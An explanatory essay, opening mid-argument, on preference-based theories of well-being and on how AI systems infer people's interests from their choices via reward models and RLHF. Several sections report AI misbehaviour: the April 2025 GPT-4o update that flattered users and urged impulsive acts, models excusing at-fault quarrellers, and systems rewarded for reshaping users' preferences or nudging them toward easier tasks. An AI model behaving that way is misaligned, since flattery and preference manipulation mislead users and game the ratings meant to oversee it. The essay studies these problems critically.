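The bare preference-satisfaction principle can still be true even if this objection is right, because it only compares options for one person. The objection challenges the larger claim that people's preferences are all we need to work out how well off they are.

### Preferring to be someone else

Several economists tried to compare people's well-being without giving up ordinalism, using extended preferences. These are preferences between whole lives, including the characteristics of the person living each one. Suppose Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. You might prefer eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. Such a preference ranks one person's situation against another's.

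Broome explains why your preference for living as Makena rather than as Laurence doesn't yet show that Makena is better off. According to the preference-satisfaction principle, it implies only that living as Makena would be better *for you*. If somebody else has the opposite extended preference, we have no reason to go by yours rather than hers.

So it would help if everyone had the same extended preferences. Harsanyi and Kolm argued that they must, provided we describe the lives fully enough. Roughly, the argument goes:

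1. Causes such as upbringing and education determine what a person prefers.
2. Anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences, so the same psychological laws apply to everyone.
3. We can include all of these causes in our descriptions of the lives.
4. Nothing is then left to make people disagree, so everyone must rank the lives in the same way.

Broome replies that the last step confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. He knows that if he were a financial adviser, he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now. But adding the adviser's upbringing and values to the description of her life doesn't change his preference for an academic's life, because he still has an academic's values when he compares the two. Kolm seems to believe that thinking about a cause of your preferences frees you from its influence, which Broome calls "a fantasy".

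A simpler case shows the mistake. Suppose it were a law of psychology that people prefer the food they grew up with. The law would apply to everyone, but people from Naples and Osaka would still prefer different food. They would also disagree about whether it is better to grow up in Naples eating Neapolitan food or in Osaka eating Japanese food.

Kolm and Broome later debated the distinction in print in 1994. Hammond suggests that a person's "ethical type", which includes her tastes, could be both a cause and an object of preference. This is compatible with Broome's point, since he allows that the same thing can play both roles, as comfort does in his example.

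Hammond also proposes a way to fix the multipliers. In Harsanyi's theory, an impartial person imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society. Hammond instead lets her choose between different chances of being each person, and argues that her choices would fix the multipliers. But Broome would presumably choose a high chance of being the academic, and the adviser would choose a high chance of being the adviser. If so, their choices would fix different multipliers.

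### If you were Makena, would anything of you be left?

Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's first, and he accepts most of it. If you took on all of Makena's characteristics, nothing of your own personality would remain, so her life would be exactly as good for you as it would be for her. The same is true of anyone else who took on her characteristics. Therefore, if her life is better than Laurence's for one of us, it is better for all of us. Since people prefer what is better for them, we must all prefer her life.

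Broome rejects only the final step, which relies on the preference-satisfaction principle. On the constitutive reading, your preference for Makena's life would make it better than Laurence's, but your preference can hardly make Makena better off than Laurence. On the tracking reading, people's preferences can be mistaken, so the argument shows at most that well-informed and rational people have the same extended preferences. Broome finds even that implausible, because he doubts that either he or the financial adviser is ill informed or irrational.

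Broome therefore thinks the principle is false for extended preferences. He suspects its defenders assume that a good life consists of one thing, such as happiness, so each life contains a definite amount of it. If that were true, there would always be a fact about which of two lives was better, and well-informed people could agree on it.

### Sympathy instead of empathy

Adler accepts that people's extended preferences can differ, but thinks Harsanyi also misunderstood what such preferences are. Harsanyi asks us to imagine ourselves in another person's position, with her tastes, and Adler objects that this can be impossible. Sue Dean, who was born in 1980, may be able to imagine being rich or powerful, but she could not have been Cleopatra, because nobody born in 1980 could have been born in the first century BC.

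Greaves and Lederman answer that we can make sense of preferences about being someone else. The madman Heimson can believe "I am Hume" without believing that Heimson is Hume. Similarly, Sue Dean can prefer being Cleopatra to being Shakespeare without wanting Sue Dean to be identical to either. She doesn't have to forget who she is, since people often prefer things they know aren't so. Someone with an incurable illness, for example, can prefer to be well.

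Adler's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose five people have incomes ranging from $20,000 to $100,000. Someone who cares equally about all five may not mind which of them she is, because the five incomes are the same whoever she is. But the richest is presumably better off than the poorest. So extended preferences may reflect moral concern rather than well-being, as ordinary preferences sometimes do.

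To avoid these problems, Adler relies on sympathy, in the sense of caring about someone. If Sue wants to compare two lives that Cleopatra might have led, she asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. This doesn't require her to imagine being Cleopatra. But she can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so to compare their lives she just judges which is better off.

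This may look circular, because it explains well-being in terms of judgements about well-being. Adler compares it with saying that an object is red if it looks red to normal observers. Greaves and Lederman object that the aim was to base comparisons on preferences, whereas a judgement that Cleopatra is better off than Shakespeare is a belief. If they are right, Adler may have found a reasonable way to compare people, but he has given up trying to do so with preferences alone.

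Since people's judgements differ, Broome also needs a way to combine them. Under one rule he considers, Cleopatra is at least as well off as Shakespeare only if every suitably informed person agrees that she is. The rule treats everyone's opinion equally, but a single dissenter can prevent a comparison.

### Three unattractive options

Greaves and Lederman argue that extended preferences can't provide the comparisons we need, even if we find a good way to combine them. We can adapt one of their arguments to the restaurant. Makena thinks meat is the better choice even for someone with Laurence's tastes, and Laurence thinks the same about fish for someone with hers. Suppose too that everyone would rather be Makena eating fish than Laurence eating fish, and Laurence eating meat than Makena eating meat. Then:

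1. Makena is better off with meat than with fish, because she prefers it.
2. Makena with fish is better off than Laurence with fish, because everyone prefers her position.
3. Laurence is better off with fish than with meat, because he prefers it.
4. Laurence with meat is better off than Makena with meat, because everyone prefers his position.

This takes us in a circle, from Makena with meat back to Makena with meat, so the four claims can't all be true. The circle would disappear if everyone had to rank Makena's possible meals as she does, and Laurence's as he does. Harsanyi accepted a requirement like this, which he called the principle of acceptance. Greaves and Lederman think a defender of extended preferences has three options:

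- **Ask only for ordinary information and consistency.** People can then be rational and still reject the principle of acceptance. Olga, who values academic life, might prefer to be an academic even if she had a banker's tastes. The theory may then imply that something is worse for a person although she prefers it for herself, which conflicts with the idea it was meant to save.
- **Require people's preferences to respect all the facts about who is better off.** This secures the principle of acceptance. But if rational people can still disagree about different people's lives, we can't compare lives they disagree about. If one rational person regards education as a curse, an educated life is not better than another person's life that is the same except for the education.
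- **Require people's preferences to match those facts exactly.** Everyone then agrees by definition. But whether a person's preferences are rational now depends on who is better off, and who is better off depends on rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this with saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about mathematics.

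The third option also makes Robert's ideal preferences depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no interest in her, because he must agree with whatever she would ideally prefer.

A defender might choose the second option and accept that many lives have no ranking. Broome accepts this about academics and financial advisers. But he is sure that some lives are better than others, and it would be strange if one eccentric opinion about education could change that.

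### Can utilitarianism rest on preferences alone?

Utilitarians add up people's well-being, so they need to know how much better one thing is than another, not just which is better. In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, Broome asks how much of this information preferences can provide. He thinks preferences alone are not enough, because if good depends on preferences, something else must determine *how* it depends on them. We could let people's preferences determine that too, but then we would need a way to get from those preferences to an answer.

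Broome thinks a defender of preferences can safely accept some additions of this sort. It would damage her position much more if she had to add that good depends on something besides preferences, for example that knowledge is good for people whether or not they prefer to have it.

Harsanyi thought expected utility could measure how strong people's preferences are. By Paul's present preferences, his life as a struggling artist scores 0.8, the worst life 0 and the best life 1. If these scores measure well-being, moving from the worst life to his present one would add four times as much well-being as moving from his present life to the best.

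But people may be cautious about well-being itself, as Adler notes and Broome's example of the hours of philosophy showed. If Paul's well-being in each life is the square of its score, the first step is worth less than twice as much as the second. We can't tell from his choices between gambles which scale is right.

To get strengths from such choices, we again need Bernoulli's hypothesis, which ranks gambles by expected well-being. Greaves and Lederman name Amartya Sen and John Weymark as critics of this use of expected utility and cite Broome's chapter as a defence. The hypothesis isn't itself a preference, but it seems that a defender of preferences could accept it, since it is only a claim about how a person's preferences determine her good.

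Even if it is true, it doesn't tell us how Paul's 0.8 compares with anyone else's. Greaves and Lederman briefly suggest two other ways to compare people. One is by position in their rankings. If two people rank the same ten situations, they are equally well off in their third-best situations. This method uses only preferences. But someone who hardly cares which of the ten she gets would count as no better off in her worst situation than someone who finds hers unbearable.

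The other suggestion is that strengths of desire are basic facts that we can compare between people, as when we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. Heathwood's sums already require each person's desires to have strengths. Greaves and Lederman think this approach is at least as promising as the first, though hardly anyone has explored it. An economist would find it difficult to use. Both children will take the ice cream if offered it, and what each would give up for it only shows how much that child wants it compared with other things.

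## What can an AI system learn about a person's interests from her choices?

Suppose the designers of an app have to decide whether to offer a woman short videos or a book first, and they have a record of which she chose on earlier evenings. To work out from this record what would be good for her, they need two inferences, one from her choices to her preferences and another from her preferences to her well-being.

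On the dispositional definition of preference, a person prefers whatever she would choose, so inferring her preferences from her choices looks easy. But the system's designers also want to predict choices she hasn't made yet, and people don't always choose the same thing in what looks like the same situation. Economists who rely on the preference-satisfaction principle make a second inference, from what she prefers to what is good for her. AI researchers can easily make both inferences at once, because they often use a single number, the "reward", for what a person chooses, what she wants and what is good for her.

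### How systems turn choices into scores

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system a reward function, which scores the results of its actions, and the system learns by trial and error to get a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with someone's behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it. If a driver regularly takes a slow road to avoid a toll, a function that counts both money and minutes explains her route better than one that counts only minutes.

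The first methods looked for the reward function that made the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain. Most researchers now allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often but not always. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With two options, the formula becomes a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

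> P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbot developers apply the same formula to ratings. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. Then they fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer, so that its scores predict the ratings as well as possible. Finally, they train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

The people who rate a chatbot's answers are usually not the people who will use it, and developers often ask them a narrow question, such as which answer follows the instructions better. Tan and colleagues point out that these ratings are judgements about how good something is as an answer. A reward model could predict them perfectly and still be a poor guide to what is good for the person reading the answer.

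### A benefit or a temptation?

Suppose the woman picks videos on 80 per cent of evenings. If we set β at 1, the formula gives the difference between the two scores:

> U(videos) − U(book) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386

It is natural to conclude that an evening of videos is better for her by 1.386 units. But suppose that temptation also affects what she chooses, without making it any better for her. Then 1.386 is the sum of the benefit and the temptation, and many pairs of numbers fit:

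| Benefit of videos over the book | Pull of temptation | Total | Evenings with videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 80% |
| 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 80% |
| −1 | 2.386 | 1.386 | 80% |

In the last row, videos are worse for her than the book, but she chooses them exactly as often as in the other rows. If we watched her for another thousand evenings, we could measure the 80 per cent more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which row is right. The formula allows only for random mistakes, which average out over many evenings. Temptation makes her favour videos every time, so the formula treats it as part of her preference.

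Observing her in different circumstances would help. Suppose she can choose each morning what the app will offer that evening, and temptation doesn't affect her morning choices. She would then choose videos on 80 per cent of mornings if the first row is right, but on only about 27 per cent if the last row is. This is like the phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which people set a day ahead. But the conclusion assumes that her morning choices are the undistorted ones. Perhaps she picks the book in the morning because she likes to think of herself as a reader, and we can't tell from her choices whether this is so.

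The formula also can't distinguish options that are equally good for her from options that have no ranking, and Broome thinks some pairs have none. If she took videos and the book equally often, the formula would give a difference of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, as if the two were equally good. Tan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy while at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A single score for each option can't represent such a pair, so they suggest using several scores, one for each kind of value, or a range of scores.

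### Could any goal explain what she does?

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which stands for what she really wants, and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her rationality and biases. They suppose that an observer knows her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function could together explain her behaviour if p(R) = π.

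They prove that for *any* reward function, some planner makes it fit. The proof takes one line, because we can always suppose that her planner produces the behaviour π whatever her goals are. Here are three of the strange explanations that fit the woman with the videos:

- She has no goals at all, and just behaves as she does.
- Her only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does, and she always achieves it.
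- Her only goal at each moment is to avoid what she does, and she always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't tell which explanation is right by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do when several fit their data. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each of the three strange explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour and one short extra instruction, so all three are close to the simplest possible. If we take a sensible explanation and reverse both the goals and the planner, we get someone who has the opposite goals and always plans as if they were reversed. Her behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

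A sensible explanation is probably longer than the strange ones, because a realistic planner must include many details of human error. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits a person's choices, which is enough to show that choices alone can't establish what is good for her. Their claims about simplicity are less secure. These depend on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are complex is offered only as a conjecture. The simplicity claims still matter because the first reply most people would think of is to choose the simplest explanation.

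To get around the result, a system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's goals or rationality that nobody can derive from observing her. People rely on them constantly. When a man loses at chess, we assume he was trying to win and played badly, although his moves would also fit a wish to lose. People often agree in such judgements, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many of these assumptions.

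Some researchers assume that people have a particular bias, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate the strength of the bias and the person's preferences together. This could work for the woman choosing between Friday's benefit and Saturday's, provided the researchers have already decided that her impatience on Friday is a bias. Tan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so they give more weight to a choice made after long thought than to a quick one. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a version of this idea would be easy to put into practice.

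An AI system could also ask her what is good for her, but her answer is behaviour too, so we would need to assume that she is sincere and knows what is good for her. This assumption is reasonable in many cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Hausman's platitudes about enjoyment and illness could also serve as normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann don't make this connection. They compare their result with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is, and they discuss Samuelson's revealed preference, but they don't cite Broome.

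### Do longer visits mean happier users?

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study what happens when a platform treats choices as a measure of benefit. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

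In their model, each user has a thoughtful self and an impulsive self. She looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to her thoughtful self, while she is still interested;
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead;
- q is the probability, after each item, that her thoughtful self is still interested;
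- p is the probability that an item grabs her impulsive self, so that she goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two parts. She first looks at items that her thoughtful self wants to see, and then she may be stuck for a while, looking at items that only her impulsive self wants. On average:

> Items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
>
> Net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

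The platform can observe the first quantity but not the second. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, and the platform tries out two changes to its content:

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.87 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| More moreish | 0.71 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 0 |

Both changes lengthen her visits by half. One makes her better off, while the other removes everything she gained from visiting. If the platform made its content even more moreish, she would be better off staying away, and in the model she stops visiting. The platform's managers would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

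Moreish content need not be bad for her, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.8p, so that it would be 1.9 when p is 0.5. As the content becomes more moreish, her net benefit rises from 2.5 when p is 0 to 3.5 when p is 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.86. So longer visits can be a good sign when p is below 0.5 and a bad sign when it is higher.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform is trying to make its users happy. They want to show that even a well-meaning platform can harm people by misreading their choices, so greed isn't needed to explain the harm, though it may well contribute.

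This model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real platforms make the mistake. It also assumes that users correctly predict how much good an average visit will do them. Those who underestimate their self-control problems may keep visiting even when it makes them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative assumption when they count the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones, as Allcott and colleagues did when they sided with people's plans for their phones.

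### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared how Twitter (now X) ranked tweets with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

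Overall, users liked the tweets that Twitter had selected slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its selection of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site when they saw its selection than when they saw the most recent tweets first.

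So for political tweets, a designer would draw different conclusions depending on whether she looked at how people behave or at what they say they want. The difference is modest, and for tweets in general, people's behavior roughly matches what they say they want. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the researchers studied them at only one point in time.

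Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. They took the 20 or so tweets that each user had assessed and picked the ten she rated highest. The new list contained less anger and hostility, and people felt happier reading it. But hostility fell almost entirely because the list had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

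This last result is a warning against treating what people say they want as a measure of their well-being. A reader may sincerely want to see her opponents insulted, and it is a further question whether this does her any good. The survey provides better evidence for the first inference, from choices to preferences, but it doesn't establish the second. (Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Milli and colleagues don't cite Broome.)

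### Flattery

A chatbot that learns from people's approval may learn to flatter them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time, and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

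Part of the cause was a new reward signal based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that, according to OpenAI, this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. The company could have caught the problem earlier, because some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off". But according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI released it because users had rated it well in comparison tests.

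In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading an answer. If the answer encourages her to send a furious email to her boss, she may feel differently about it the next day, after she has given her rating.

OpenAI added that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. That is surely true, but giving each user the personality she likes best wouldn't solve this problem, because the people who most enjoy flattery would get the most of it.

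OpenAI's account explains how the model came to flatter people, but not how the flattery affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were. On average, eleven AI models told 51 per cent of them that they weren't at fault.

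The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people had an eight-round conversation about a real quarrel of their own, with a chatbot that the researchers had adjusted either to flatter or not to. Compared with the people who got the other kind of answer, those who got flattery responded as follows:

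| | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far they thought they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report similar findings in the version published in *Science*, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

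The experiments don't quite show that the flattery was worse for the people who preferred it. The researchers measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not whether they lost a friend or regretted what they did. Someone who refuses to apologise may wrong the other person without being worse off herself. Nobody had established who was to blame in the real quarrels either, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated.

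Still, people usually ask for advice because they want to understand their situation better. If flattery leaves them understanding it worse, they don't get what they asked for, and they can't easily tell, because the flattery also convinces them that they were right. Their high ratings would then be a mistake, like the students' belief that the longer cold-water trial had hurt less. A developer who trains a chatbot on those ratings teaches it to cause more such mistakes.

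### Should machines serve people's preferences?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

Uncertainty about what is better for a person gives an AI system a reason to ask her. Suppose an app's designers think an evening of videos is equally likely to be better for the woman than the book by 1.386 or worse by 1. Offering videos has an expected benefit of ½ × 1.386 − ½ × 1, or 0.193. If the app could first find out which is true, it would offer videos only when they are better for her, and the expected benefit would be ½ × 1.386, or 0.693. Asking her is therefore worthwhile as long as asking itself reduces the benefit by less than 0.5. A system that was certain videos were better for her would never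 ask. But asking helps only if her reply is good evidence, so the designers still need a normative assumption.

Russell's proposal is about what machines should do, and someone can accept it without believing the preference-satisfaction principle. Similarly, Broome was inclined to let the farmers in the valley have their way without accepting that principle.

Tan and colleagues reject the proposal that AI systems should aim to satisfy people's preferences. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to people, not what AI systems should aim to satisfy. This resembles the view that preferences are evidence of well-being, but Tan and colleagues are concerned with values in general, not only with what is good for each person.

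They also distinguish three kinds of preference that researchers conflate. *Elicited preferences* are whatever a training method collects, *welfare preferences* are about a person's own good, and *all-things-considered preferences* include her moral views. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be a good guide to how much they would enjoy it but a poor guide to whether they think the company should build it.

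They propose instead that an AI system should meet the standards that fit its role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should behave as a good assistant would. It would be uncertain about what a person wanted, and it would sometimes give her deeper values priority over her immediate requests. If she faced a choice between options with no ranking, it would help her understand them and leave the decision to her.

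This seems a sensible description of good help, and it explains what was wrong with the flattering update, since a good assistant wouldn't encourage someone's worst impulses. But to put a person's deeper values before her request, the assistant still has to infer those values from the same choices and remarks. Tan and colleagues leave it to society to agree on the standards.

Of these authors, Tan and colleagues engage most with the debate about welfare. They take the word "preferentist" from an article on preference satisfaction by the philosopher H. E. Baber, and they cite Harsanyi's theorem, as well as Sen and Martha Nussbaum on adaptive preferences. They don't cite Broome, although several of their points are close to his.

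Other researchers still target preferences but try to learn the more reflective ones. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that takes account of when people return to a platform. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model this is a good idea, because the thoughtful self decides whether to visit. Other methods try to estimate what someone would want if she had better information. These are versions of idealised preference, so they face the same difficulties as the philosophers' versions.

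A designer could instead measure well-being directly, for example by asking users every month how their lives are going. This would reveal some harms that ratings of single answers miss, but the monthly reports would be hard to learn from. Even four weeks away from Facebook changed people's reported well-being only slightly, so the effect of one evening's videos would be far too small to detect in one person's monthly report. The designer would also have to decide which questions to ask, and so which theory of well-being to rely on.

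Departing from people's own preferences risks paternalism, and designers who think they know better than their users could do a lot of harm, especially if millions of people use the same system. Hiding the videos would take something from the woman, but offering the book first and leaving the videos one tap away would not, and the designers have to put something first anyway. They could also let her decide in advance which of her choices the app should learn from, as the people who set phone limits did for themselves.

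### Systems that change what people want

So far we have supposed that the system only observes the woman's preferences, but what it shows her may also change them. She might now score an evening of reading at 5 and an evening of videos at 2, but after a month of videos, she would score reading at 3 and videos at 8. A system designed to maximize her total score over a year would show her videos until her tastes changed, because it could then get 8 each evening instead of 5, without having found out what she wanted.

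This doesn't show that the change is good for her. The 5 and the 8 come from different sets of preferences and, as with Broome's example of comfort and excitement, we can't assume they are on a common scale.

We could instead tell the system to always use her original scores. It would then have no reason to change her tastes, but it would also ignore changes that she welcomes. If she came to love a difficult composer after months of listening, it would still treat the music as something she dislikes.

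Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal way to study such cases. (Russell is one of the authors.) Researchers usually model a system's decisions as a sequence of steps from one state of the world to another, with a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a parameter θ for the person's current outlook:

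> R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score, by the standards of outlook θ, of taking action a in state s and reaching state s′.

The same step can score well by one outlook and badly by another, and the system's actions can affect which outlook the person has. Carroll and colleagues used this model to compare eight definitions of alignment with a person whose preferences can change. They found that each one either may allow influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical. They also showed that existing training methods may reward a system for influencing people in questionable ways.

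These results concern what a system could gain from influencing people, and they don't show that any particular product does so on purpose. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that a short conversation can change how people see their own conduct, and that people give higher ratings to the chatbot that leads them to see it more favorably. Together, these findings give reason to worry about training chatbots on ratings that people give after long conversations.

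Tan and colleagues describe a related risk. If a system gets a separate score for each task its user sets and tries to maximise the total, it has an incentive to persuade her to set easier tasks. They suggest designing systems that have no preference between different sets of tasks, though they say it is unclear how to do this on a large scale.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people partly form their preferences while using AI systems, rather than simply revealing them. If we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't distinguish one that respects their agency from one that has shaped what they want. This is also a problem for the idealised version of the preference-satisfaction principle, unless the ideal conditions rule out the wrong kinds of influence.

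Both a good teacher and a casino change what people want, so we need a way to tell which kinds of influence are wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating someone if it steers her into situations where she serves her own goals very badly. This test would cover the casino, but we could apply it only if we already knew the person's goals. It would also miss a system that changed those goals.

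Another test is whether the woman would approve of the change if she knew how it happened. If the app's designers told her that it had shown her videos until she lost interest in books, she might be annoyed and go back to reading. Or she might say she likes videos now, just as the girl who never went to school might say she likes staying at home. Her approval would then come from the preferences the app had given her.
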